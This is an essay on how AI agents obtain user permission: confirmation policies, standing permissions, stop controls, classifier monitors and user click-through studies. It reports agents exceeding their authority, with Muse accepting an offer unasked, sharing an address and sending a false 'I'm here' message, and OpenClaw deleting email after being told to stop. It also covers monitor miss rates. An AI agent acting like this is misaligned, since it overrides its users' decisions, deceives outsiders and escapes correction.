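An agent also may not always follow its stated policy on when to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier agent asked 91.0% of the time when it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For critical actions, the agent asked 100% of the time before financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, it also had a "watch mode" that paused its work whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

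OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when it must pause for approval, for example before a purchase. According to Astra's 2026 card, the company tested its models with and without the policy on office tasks full of traps, such as ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. The table shows the card's figures for how often each model did something it shouldn't have.

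| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

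These figures aren't confirmation rates, and they don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult. Even so, the policy more than halved the older model's overall rate and barely changed the newer one's, probably because a careful model makes fewer mistakes for a prompt to prevent. The main exception is transactions, where the policy still removed more than a third of Astra's unauthorised ones. It didn't remove the rest, so an agent with a policy about purchases may still make one without asking.

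OpenAI wrote a separate policy for its "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra that start work without being asked. Human testers had found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI says a revised policy mitigated these weaknesses in the situations it tested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

### The cost of asking

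Whether an agent should ask depends partly on whether the answer is worth the interruption. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated interruption as a decision under uncertainty. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the chance that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and start filling in the appointment. The value of each option depends on whether she wants the help, so the program can compare their expected values. Roughly, it should do nothing when the chance is low, ask when it is moderate, and act when it is high.

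The same method works for an agent that is about to act. The table sets out the quantities, with made-up numbers for Maria's flight.

| Symbol | Meaning | Maria's flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if a wrong action goes ahead | $400 |
| d | Chance that Maria catches a wrong action if asked | 0.9 or 0.136 |
| c | Cost of interrupting her | $0.50 |
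| r | Chance that she refuses a right action by mistake | 0.05 |
| B | Value of a right action | $20 |

The value B is only $20 because the agent merely saves Maria the trouble of booking the flight herself. The interruption costs about a minute of her time at $30 an hour.

If the agent buys the ticket without asking, the expected value is (1 − p)·B − p·L. If it asks, a right purchase goes ahead only when she doesn't refuse it by mistake, and a wrong one only when she fails to catch it. The expected value of asking is therefore (1 − p)·(1 − r)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the agent should ask when

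d·p·L > c + (1 − p)·r·B

The left side is the loss that the prompt prevents on average. The right side is the loss that asking causes through the interruption and the good purchases Maria turns down.

For the flight, asking costs $0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $20 = $1.48. If Maria catches 90% of errors, the prompt saves 0.9 × 0.02 × $400 = $7.20, so the agent should ask. If she catches only 13.6%, it saves $1.09, so the agent should not ask. The break-even catch rate is 18.5%. Whether a prompt is worthwhile therefore depends on how carefully people read it as well as on the action.

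Whether an agent should ask also depends on how often it makes mistakes. If the chance of error falls to 0.002, the prompt saves only $0.72 even when Maria is attentive, which is less than it costs. This is one reason to expect companies to remove prompts as their models improve.

Each prompt may also make people less careful with later ones, an effect called consent fatigue. Suppose one prompt lowers Maria's catch rate by 0.002 on each of the next 100 prompts about similar purchases. That adds 100 × 0.002 × 0.02 × $400 = $1.60 to the cost of asking, more than doubling it to $3.08. The loss comes later, on other actions, so a designer who considers each prompt separately will add too many. If the agent asks Maria to approve a calendar entry, the main harm may be that she is less careful when it asks about the card payment.

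The inequality compares asking with acting, but the agent can also do neither. Suppose the chance of error is 0.06 and Maria, who doesn't read the prompt carefully, catches 13.6% of errors. Asking is better than acting, because the prompt saves $3.26 and costs $1.44. But the expected value of asking is still −$3.38, so the agent should leave the booking to her.

A more serious difficulty is how to estimate p. If the agent does it, the agent will skip the prompt when it is confidently wrong, which is when Demski thought consent would be most useful. An attacker can exploit this by choosing actions that look routine. Developers can do better by using past records to estimate error rates and catch rates for whole classes of action, much as an insurer prices a class of driver. This is a good argument for sorting by risk, though it means that Maria gets the prompts that suit the average user.

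### Checking for errors and getting permission

Under the expected-cost rule, a prompt's only benefit is the mistakes it catches. Suppose the agent reads in Maria's email that her sister is behind on her rent. It knows that Maria has sent her sister $400 twice before, and it is 99.9% sure that she would want to do so again. Then p is 0.001, and even if Maria is attentive, the prompt saves only $0.36, while asking costs $1.50, so under the rule the agent should send the money.

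Most people would object that the money is Maria's and that she hasn't agreed to give it away. However good its evidence, the agent has only her hypothetical consent. Wang and colleagues cite a system, AutoPermissions, that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and they suggest using such predictions to draft rules that the user can edit. A prediction with 99.9% accuracy would be more useful, but it still wouldn't be her decision.

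A prompt can therefore be used to check for errors or to get permission. Maria asked for a flight, so she has already given most of the permission the agent needs, and the prompt is mainly there in case the agent has picked the wrong weekend. With the gift, there is almost nothing to check, and the agent asks because the decision is hers.

Meta's rule on purchases makes sense as a rule about permission, since it leaves every spending decision to the person whose money it is. It is hard to justify as a check for errors, because with the same error and catch rates as for the flight, a prompt about a $3 purchase would save about five cents. Meta may also want to avoid arguments about charges, and "every purchase" is easier to remember than a formula.

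Sentinel and Auto-review can check for errors in Maria's place, and neither becomes less careful with repetition. But a second model can't give permission on her behalf. It can at most work out whether she has already given it, and even that seems to be harder than spotting danger. When OpenAI tested Auto-review on actions it should block, it did slightly worse where it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Some of the information needed is in the user's head, and Wang and colleagues argue that no model can supply it, however capable it becomes.

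Inattention also affects the two functions differently. If Maria catches too few errors to justify the interruption, the developer can remove the prompt and rely on a second model or an undo button. If the prompt was there to get permission, removing it doesn't help, because an absent-minded click is poor evidence that she authorised the gift, but it is better than no click. The developer has to find a better way of asking, or the agent can't send the money.

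It seems clearer to decide whether an action needs permission that Maria hasn't given before applying the expected-cost rule. If it does, the agent asks. The rule can handle the other cases. One could instead add a term W to the left side of the formula, for the wrong done by acting without permission. This works tolerably well for small matters. If the agent puts Maria's bank statements in date order, W is close to zero and the burden of asking outweighs it. But for the gift, W would have to be large enough to outweigh the other terms whatever their values, and then the formula would add nothing to the statement that the agent must ask.

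The two kinds of prompt still compete for the same attention. If a company asks for permission at every opportunity, even out of respect for its users, they will stop paying attention and their answers will lose their value. The company should cut the error checks that something else can perform, so that Maria sees fewer prompts and a larger share of them concern decisions only she can make.

### Actions that can't be undone

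When the purpose of asking is to catch errors, irreversibility matters because it increases L. Suppose the airline lets Maria cancel free of charge within a day. If there is an 80% chance that she notices a wrong date in time, and cancelling takes effort worth $5 to her, the expected loss from a wrong booking is 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $400 = $84. Even if she would catch nine errors in ten, a prompt would still save $1.51, three cents more than it costs. A reliable way of undoing a purchase can provide nearly all the benefit of a prompt, and it interrupts her only when something has gone wrong.

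Being able to undo an action makes acting without permission less serious, but it doesn't replace permission. If the agent sends the $400 and Maria's sister sends it back, nobody has lost any money. But the agent has still used Maria's money without her agreement, and she may have to explain to her sister why she wanted it returned.

When an action is irreversible, the prompt is Maria's last chance to refuse, so the agent should ask just before it acts, when the details are final, as well as when she approves the plan. It could also wait a few minutes after she clicks Allow, to give her time to notice a mistake or change her mind. The delay wouldn't suit a fare that is about to expire, but few of the messages that agents send are that urgent.

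Irreversibility still isn't a good test by itself. Maria's agent can't unsend the email telling her sister when she will land, but that hardly matters. Opening her divorce lawyer's letters changes no files and moves no money, so software that checks only for changes would not flag it. But once the agent has sent what it read to a company's servers, Maria has no sure way of getting it back. An agent that stopped only for the actions on Mistral's list would ask her before sending the arrival time but open the letters without asking.

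## Does permission given in advance cover what the agent does later?

Users would soon tire of approving every message an agent sends, so many products also accept a standing permission, which the user gives once for a whole class of future actions. This saves time, but the user has to give permission before knowing how the agent will use it. In September 2026, a man in Toronto discovered that he had allowed an agent to do more than he thought.

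### The keyboard sale

As an experiment, consumer technology reviewer Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse deal with buyers for a Logitech keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026). Muse had offered him a choice between one-off and permanent permission, and he picked "Allow Always" (*Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, 2026).

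Muse then accepted a buyer's offer and sent him the address. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* describes screenshots of their chat, in which the buyer wrote that he would try to come between eight and ten that evening and would message first. He drove for half an hour, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, and reached the building at about 9:15. Robb was out. The buyer sent several messages, and at 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, so the buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to him in Robb's name, offered to try again another day, and then told Robb.

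David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, first said that in similar cases the company had found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robb disputed this, because Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. Robb then reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton later said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls" (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026).

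Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Robb published the screenshots, which show the address in the chat, the time the buyer proposed, and Muse's report of the evening. That report is weaker evidence than a log, because a language model composed it afterwards. Robb accepts that he gave a standing permission for Marketplace messages, which fits Meta's finding. But he is the only source for what he expected when he clicked and for Meta's promise to make the prompt clearer. Mint pointed out that the screenshots don't show why Muse gave out the address or treated the pickup as approved. The template explains why Muse gave out the address, but not why it accepted the offer.

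Meta has admitted one mistake, involving a different item. Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story based on an interview with Robb.

### What fixes the scope of a permission

One answer is that a permission covers whatever the person giving it meant to permit, which fits the mental view of consent. Robb says he thought Muse would check with him before sharing his address or accepting an offer. If he did, then on this answer Muse had no permission to do either on its own, however Meta had worded the prompt.

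This view respects Robb's authority over his own home, but it means only he can report what he allowed. It also assumes he had an intention about each thing Muse might do. He may have clicked with only the thought of getting fewer notifications. In that case, there is no fact about whether he meant to permit a visit at nine in the evening.

Another answer is that a permission covers what its words convey to a competent reader. Both the agent and an auditor can read those words. Permission to send Marketplace messages covers the reply with the address, since Robb had typed the address in. But it also covers haggling, accepting offers, promising to be at home and lying, because people do all of these by sending messages. A permission that names only the channel therefore puts almost no limit on what the agent does through it. We wouldn't think that a man who lets his assistant answer the phone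 has allowed the assistant to sell his car to a caller.

The user's other instructions also limit what a permission covers. Robb had set a minimum price for the other item, so Muse went against his instructions when it suggested $100 less, even though it had permission to send messages. Meta called that an error but found no breach in the keyboard sale. The difference may be that Robb had told Muse about the minimum price but had only assumed the limit in the keyboard sale.

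Dougherty defends a third answer in a later book, *The Scope of Consent* (2021). He argues that the scope of consent depends on the evidence about how to interpret it, not on the giver's private intentions. Roughly, the permission covers what the recipient could reasonably take it to cover. In Robb's case, the evidence includes the label on the button, the address he entered, and what Meta had told its users. As Mint notes, Meta says that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases, so a user has some reason to expect Muse to ask before committing him to meet a stranger. But a pickup address has little use except to tell buyers where to come.

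The table applies the three answers to what Muse did. The column on intention relies on Robb's account.

| What Muse did | What Robb meant to permit | What the words conveyed | What one could reasonably infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered questions about the keyboard | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Accepted an offer | Not covered | Covered | Doubtful |
| Gave the buyer the address | Covered only after checking with him | Covered | Probably covered once Robb had agreed to a sale |
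| Told the buyer that Robb was home | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Suggested $100 below the minimum for another item | Not covered | Covered by the setting, but excluded by the minimum | Not covered |

Reasonable inference gives the most believable verdicts. Under it, Robb can't shrink his permission after the fact, and Meta can't stretch the word "messages" to cover a false statement about where he was. Some cases remain doubtful, but Muse could have resolved them by asking. Assuming the broadest reading of a permission is less reasonable when the recipient can check in a few seconds what it covers.

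Under Miller and Wertheimer's "fair transaction" model, the validity of the consent would also depend on whether Meta had treated Robb fairly. The company wrote the prompt, chose the label and decided which actions it would cover, so it bears much of the responsibility for any ambiguity. Similarly, courts read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it.

Fairness also depends on what Meta could have known. Muse had only Robb's click and his instructions, but Meta has millions of users and can find out what people generally think a setting means. It could show the prompt to a hundred sellers and ask which actions in the table they think it allows. If sixty expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer, Meta couldn't reasonably treat the click as permission to accept one. If only two did, Robb's complaint would be much weaker. He was also reviewing the product, and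 he picked "always" when he could have allowed a single reply, so he isn't the best example of a confused user.

### Permission that changes over time

A standing permission has to cover circumstances that didn't exist when the user gave it. Computer scientists have begun to represent this formally. Apeiron and colleagues (2025) published a computational model of consent that allows for changes in consent over time. Even without their formalism, a simple record is enough to show why time matters. The record could have these parts:

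| Symbol | Meaning | How the setting seems to have worked | What Robb says he expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The class of actions allowed | Sending Marketplace messages | Answering enquiries |
| C | Conditions that must hold | None | He confirms any offer or visit |
| s | When the permission starts | When he clicks | When he clicks |
| e | When it expires | Never | Never, since he chose "always" |
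| w | When he withdraws it | When he changes the setting | When he tells Muse to stop |

An action a at time t then has permission only if

a is in A, C holds at time t, and s ≤ t < min(e, w)

The formula requires the agent to check the permission when it acts, not only when the user clicks. It also helps locate the misunderstanding. "Allow Always" describes e, how long the permission lasts, but Robb and Meta don't disagree about that. They disagree about A and C, and the word "always" doesn't clarify either.

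Some conditions depend on facts that change from hour to hour. A reply that says "I'm here" is accurate only while Robb is at home. Muse had no way to verify that, so it should have treated the condition as unmet. Muse itself later suggested that the automatic replies stop claiming he was home.

An expiry date on permission protects the user and adds little work. Robb's permission could have ended when the keyboard sold, or after a week if nobody bought it. He would then have had to answer another prompt for his next listing, but he could have reconsidered after seeing how Muse handled the first one.

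A permission can also grow when the product changes, even if nobody touches the setting. Constantin mentions that Meta has been testing human callers behind Muse. Suppose a user allows an agent to "contact buyers" when it can only type, and an update later lets it have a person phone them. The phrase "contact buyers" still covers the call, but the user hasn't obviously agreed to have a stranger phone people on her behalf. The safest rule is to limit A to what the agent could do at time s and to ask again when its abilities change.

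We can't determine what counts as "answering enquiries" using this record alone, so people who disagree about scope will still disagree about what A contains. But the record helps because the developer has to write down the contents of A, and someone can then check whether the prompt describes them.

### Telling an agent to stop

An agent may not stop when its user withdraws permission, which the formula represents only as a time, w. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting emails anyway. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran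 to the computer and shut it down.

By her account, the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to process at once. The software replaced the earlier part with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. She posted screenshots of the chat, but the explanation is her own and not the result of an independent investigation.

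Yue's stop messages repeated a limit she had set at the start. They weren't strictly a withdrawal of consent, because she had never consented to the deletions. But they would have failed in the same way if she had approved the deletions and then changed her mind, so the case still helps explain withdrawal.

Suppose Maria has told her agent to delete old newsletters, and it is deleting three emails a second. She notices it deleting her tax receipts and decides to stop it. She takes five seconds to send a message, and another minute passes before the agent finishes its current batch and reads the message. The agent deletes 15 emails between her decision and her message, and another 180 before it stops.

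On the mental view, all 195 deletions may lack her permission, though nobody is to blame for the first 15. On the communicative view, she withdraws her permission only when she sends the message, so only the last 180 lack it. Those 180 are wrong on both views, and the developer is responsible for them because it built an agent that finishes a batch before checking for new messages.

A developer can shorten that minute by giving the user a stop control that doesn't pass through the model. If the model has to read a message, interpret it and decide what to do, the stop can fail at any of these steps. A button that makes the surrounding software reject every further request works even when the model has lost track of its instructions. The control should also be on the device the user is likely to be holding. Yue was away from the computer, the only place where she could reliably stop the agent.

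Stopping at once isn't always best. An agent that stops partway through moving a folder between two disks could leave half of the files on each. It may need to put things back in order first, much as a surgeon needs to close an incision when a patient objects. That gives the agent a reason to undo what it has started, but not to continue the task or delete more email.

An agent should also need much less evidence to stop than to start. If it mistakes "hang on" for a withdrawal of consent, Maria loses a few seconds confirming that she wants it to continue, but she may lose her receipts if it mistakes a real withdrawal for idle chat. This is a reason to treat any plausible sign of objection as a stop, even though a vague sign of approval wouldn't be enough for a payment.

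Many withdrawals are only partial. After the keyboard sale, Robb told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him. In the record's terms, he added a condition to C and left the rest unchanged. If an agent keeps such a condition only in the conversation, it can be lost when the conversation is summarized, as apparently happened to Yue. An "Allow Always" setting is usually stored outside the conversation, so summarizing doesn't affect it. The user's broad permission may then outlast the limits she later puts on it, which is the opposite of what she would want. The developer should store the permission and its limits in the same place.

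Withdrawing an agent's access doesn't erase the information it has already taken in. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. The Los Angeles Times reports that users of OpenAI's dots can turn off the sharing of memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received. A user who wants to withdraw properly therefore has to end the access and also ask for deletion, and an agent's settings page could offer both together.

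### Agents that accept terms for their users

Standing permissions become harder to control when the agent uses them to make agreements with other parties. Suppose the cheapest flight to Maria's sister is on a website that sells only to members. To open an account, the agent has to tick a box next to "I have read and accept the terms". The 9,000-word terms require members to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court and let the site share their travel plans with its partners. The agent ticks the box and buys the ticket.

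In the United States, the main rule on such contracts comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" or the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by doing something she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms.

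Maria therefore can't escape the contract just because no human read it. She may still be able to challenge the arbitration clause on other grounds, such as unfairness. Section 10 of the act protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it doesn't obviously help a person whose own agent made the error.

The drafters thought of electronic agents as tools, and held that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In their commentary, they also foresaw programs that would act autonomously and not just automatically, and they left courts room to take this into account. The act answers the commercial question of whether the website can rely on the deal, but it doesn't follow that Maria consented to everything in the terms.

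The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave a more realistic account of standard forms in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He thought that people who sign a form agree specifically to the few terms they have bargained over, such as the price. They give "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as those terms aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine what they bargained for. This is close to the reasonable-inference account of scope. It suggests that Maria's request for a flight covers ordinary terms about luggage and refunds, but probably not giving up her right to go to court, even if many websites include that term.

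Hardly anyone reads 9,000 words of terms to buy a plane ticket, but a language model can read them in seconds. Maria's agent could accept the ordinary terms and stop to tell her about the arbitration clause and the data sharing. She would then know more about the contract than if she had ticked the box herself.

The data sharing also raises a problem of onward delegation. Maria gave permission to her agent, the agent accepted the site's terms, and the terms give permission to partners whose names she has never seen. Each party can cite the permission given by the one before it, but several such steps can add up to something that nobody would have approved as a whole. The law has long had a default rule that someone with delegated authority may not pass it on without permission. An agent could follow the same default by treating its permission to buy a ticket as permission to disclose only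 what the airline needs for the flight.

### Whether software can say yes for someone

People often let others agree to things on their behalf. A buyer can authorise a solicitor to sign for a house, and a patient can appoint a relative to make medical decisions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises American law, says that a human agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes his principal wants, based on what the principal has shown him. An agent can also have apparent authority, when something the principal has said or done leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

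The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in this sense. But the distinction between the two kinds of authority is still useful for thinking about the keyboard. Muse arguably lacked anything like actual authority to accept the offer, since Robb expected to decide that himself. The buyer, however, saw messages from Robb's own account and couldn't reliably tell which came from software, so he had good reason to think that Robb had agreed to sell.

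Robb could therefore owe the buyer a keyboard and still have a complaint about how Muse sold it. The buyer, who lost an evening, has a separate complaint. The American statute wouldn't govern this sale, because Ontario has its own legislation on electronic contracts. A finding that a deal binds the user shows that the outsider could rely on it, but not that the user permitted the agent to make it, so a company is wrong to treat the contract as proof of permission.

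Robb has suggested labeling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The label would have made the buyer more cautious about "Yep I'm here!", and he might have asked for confirmation before driving over, but it wouldn't have changed what Robb permitted.

Software can clearly pass on consent that the user has already given, as an online form does. It can also choose within limits she has set. If Maria tells her agent to accept any Friday flight under $450, its acceptance of a $400 flight carries out her decision. The difficult cases are those where the agent uses its own judgement about something she hasn't decided. If a human representative does this, she can question him, dismiss him, and sue him if he went too far. She can question a program and stop using it, but she can't hold it liable, so the responsibility has to fall on her or the company that built it. Unless one of them accepts that responsibility,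 the agent's agreement is a poor justification.

Some decisions also seem too personal to leave to any representative. For example, a person usually can't send someone else to vote for her. Letting a hospital use her tissue for research might also be too personal to delegate, though sharing her itinerary isn't.

### A classifier in place of the user

Some coding agents now use a second model to make decisions that a user would otherwise make one prompt at a time. Anthropic introduced such a system, auto mode, for Claude Code in March 2026. According to its post *Claude Code auto mode*, safe actions such as reading files and edits inside the user's project folder go ahead without review. The second model, a classifier, decides whether to allow or block each riskier action.

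The classifier receives what the user wrote and the actions the agent proposes. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards approval, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which may contain an attacker's instructions. It first makes a quick judgement, then reasons at more length about anything that looks suspicious. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system involves the user again.

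Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In many of these misses, it identified the action as risky, searched for evidence of the user's approval and found something that resembled it, but didn't check whether that approval covered everything the action would affect. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program, may mean only the copies on her own computer. If the agent also deletes the ones her colleagues use, her request looks like approval but doesn't cover that deletion. Muse may have made much the same mistake with Robb's click. Testing people on the same requests would help show whether auto mode is safer than prompts, but not whether the user has agreed.

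There are at least three ways to understand what the user permits when the classifier lets an action through.

The simplest answer is that the programmer gave a standing permission when she turned auto mode on. She did, but it covers only the actions that her task reasonably requires. If it covered whatever the classifier allows, it would also cover the classifier's mistakes, and she would have no complaint about her colleagues' branches, which can't be right. She does accept some risk that the classifier will misjudge which actions the task requires, just as a driver who hands his keys to a parking attendant accepts some risk of a dent without permitting the attendant to dent the car. Her acceptance counts for more if Anthropic tells her how often the classifier misjudges, as it did when it published the 17% figure.

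She could also be said to have delegated authority to the classifier, as she might tell a colleague to approve requests while she is at lunch, and using auto mode does feel much like that. But the classifier is no more answerable than the agent it supervises. It applies instructions that Anthropic wrote and that users can partly adjust, so the discretion belongs mostly to Anthropic. This is acceptable if users know about it, and it makes clear who is to blame for a bad rule, but it doesn't show that the user made the decision.

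One could describe the classifier as working out what she would have said if the agent had asked. This is hypothetical consent, and the best-known objection to it comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

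Dworkin gave the example of a painting. Suppose that on Monday he doesn't know what his painting is worth and would accept $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, in the keyboard case, Robb hadn't accepted the price or the visit, even if there were excellent evidence that he would have accepted both if asked that afternoon.

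Dworkin also explained why hypothetical agreements seem persuasive. In his example, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One suggests abandoning the hand, and the other refuses because he expects to win. We would naturally tell him that, before the game, he would have agreed to abandon any hand with a missing card. He never did agree to that rule, and the argument persuades us because the rule is fair. When a company says that a user would have agreed to something, it often means that the action was harmless and useful. This may be a good reason to do small things without asking, but the company should then give that reason rather than appeal to consent.

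The philosopher David Enoch gives hypothetical consent a larger role. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) distinguishes autonomy as having the final say over one's life from autonomy as living by one's deepest commitments. An unconscious patient can't exercise the final say, but doctors can still treat her according to her commitments, and what she would have agreed to is a good guide to them. This seems right about the patient. The argument gives less support to an agent that acts without asking a user who is awake and easy to reach, because asking her would respect both kinds of autonomy.

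A prediction about the user can also help to interpret a decision the user did make, though. Robb never decided whether to agree to this visit, but evidence about what he would have said can help to establish whether he meant his setting to allow visits. If he would have been astonished to learn that the setting allowed home visits, that is a good reason to think it didn't.

Auto mode is easiest to defend as a standing permission whose limits the classifier interprets. On this reading, the classifier should block any action the user hasn't authorised, even when she would almost certainly like the result. But a blocked agent looks for another route, and the user may not hear about it until the third block in a row, so if the only obstacle is that she hasn't decided yet, the system should ask her straight away. A classifier supervising the keyboard sale would have had to interpret the same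 click and pickup address as Muse did. It could have stopped the message claiming that Robb was home, but only Robb could have agreed to let a stranger come that evening.

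## Do people examine the requests they approve?

A prompt about the buyer's visit would have protected Robb only if he had read it before clicking. Software has shown people prompts to accept licence agreements, cookies and security risks for decades, so researchers knew something about how people respond long before agents arrived. Many people click without reading, but the number depends on what the prompts show and how often they appear.

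### Licence agreements, apps and browser warnings

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary, made them less likely to accept. Böhme and Köpsell think that having to accept licence agreements before using a program had trained people to accept anything similar. If so, even a developer who asks rarely will get some careless answers, because people have already learned the habit from other companies' software.

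Android phones used to list an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed, but 20% could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

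Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. Some were about malware or phishing sites, and others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a website's identity.

| Warning | Share of warnings people clicked through | Clicks needed |
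| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About a tenth | 1 |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About a quarter | 2 |
| Firefox, SSL | 33.0% | 3 |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% | 1 |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while many SSL warnings came from harmless website setup mistakes, so people had some reason to take SSL warnings less seriously. That doesn't explain why people ignored Chrome's SSL warnings much more often than Firefox's. The extra clicks needed to bypass Firefox's SSL warnings may have helped, but Chrome required more clicks than Firefox to bypass malware warnings, and people still ignored Chrome's more often. Firefox also normally remembered a user's decision about a site, whereas Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt found evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see more often.

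Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts to SSL warnings and claim that users click through more than 90% of the warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies of older browsers found click-through rates that high, but the two browsers measured in everyday use both had lower rates.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve almost all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude showed users a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that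 can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. Many users may well click by reflex, but the approval rate can't show it. The table compares four imaginary reviewers, assuming that 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests approved |
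| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses only the dangerous requests | 99.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Refuses 3% of requests, including every dangerous one | 97% | 0 of 10 |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 97% | 9.7 of 10 |
| Refuses nothing | 100% | 10 of 10 |

A perfect reviewer would approve more requests than Claude Code's users do, and two reviewers who both approve 97% can be nearly as different as possible. The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have become better at proposing things they wanted. To find out whether people examine requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous and watch how people respond to them.

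### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic tested whether people examine the requests they approve with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

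The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester blocked. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
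| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person check whatever the classifier let through would have added almost nothing in this test. The person would have caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, about 8.6 of them would get past a person at these rates, and about 1.1 would get past the classifier. The classifier would also block about 40 of the 9,990 safe requests, based on Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' own use of Claude Code, in which it wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions. The classifier's two error rates come from different tests, and it changed between them.

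The test also measured consent fatigue. About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more prompts. If the decline were steady, each prompt would lower the chance of blocking a dangerous command by about a quarter of a percentage point.

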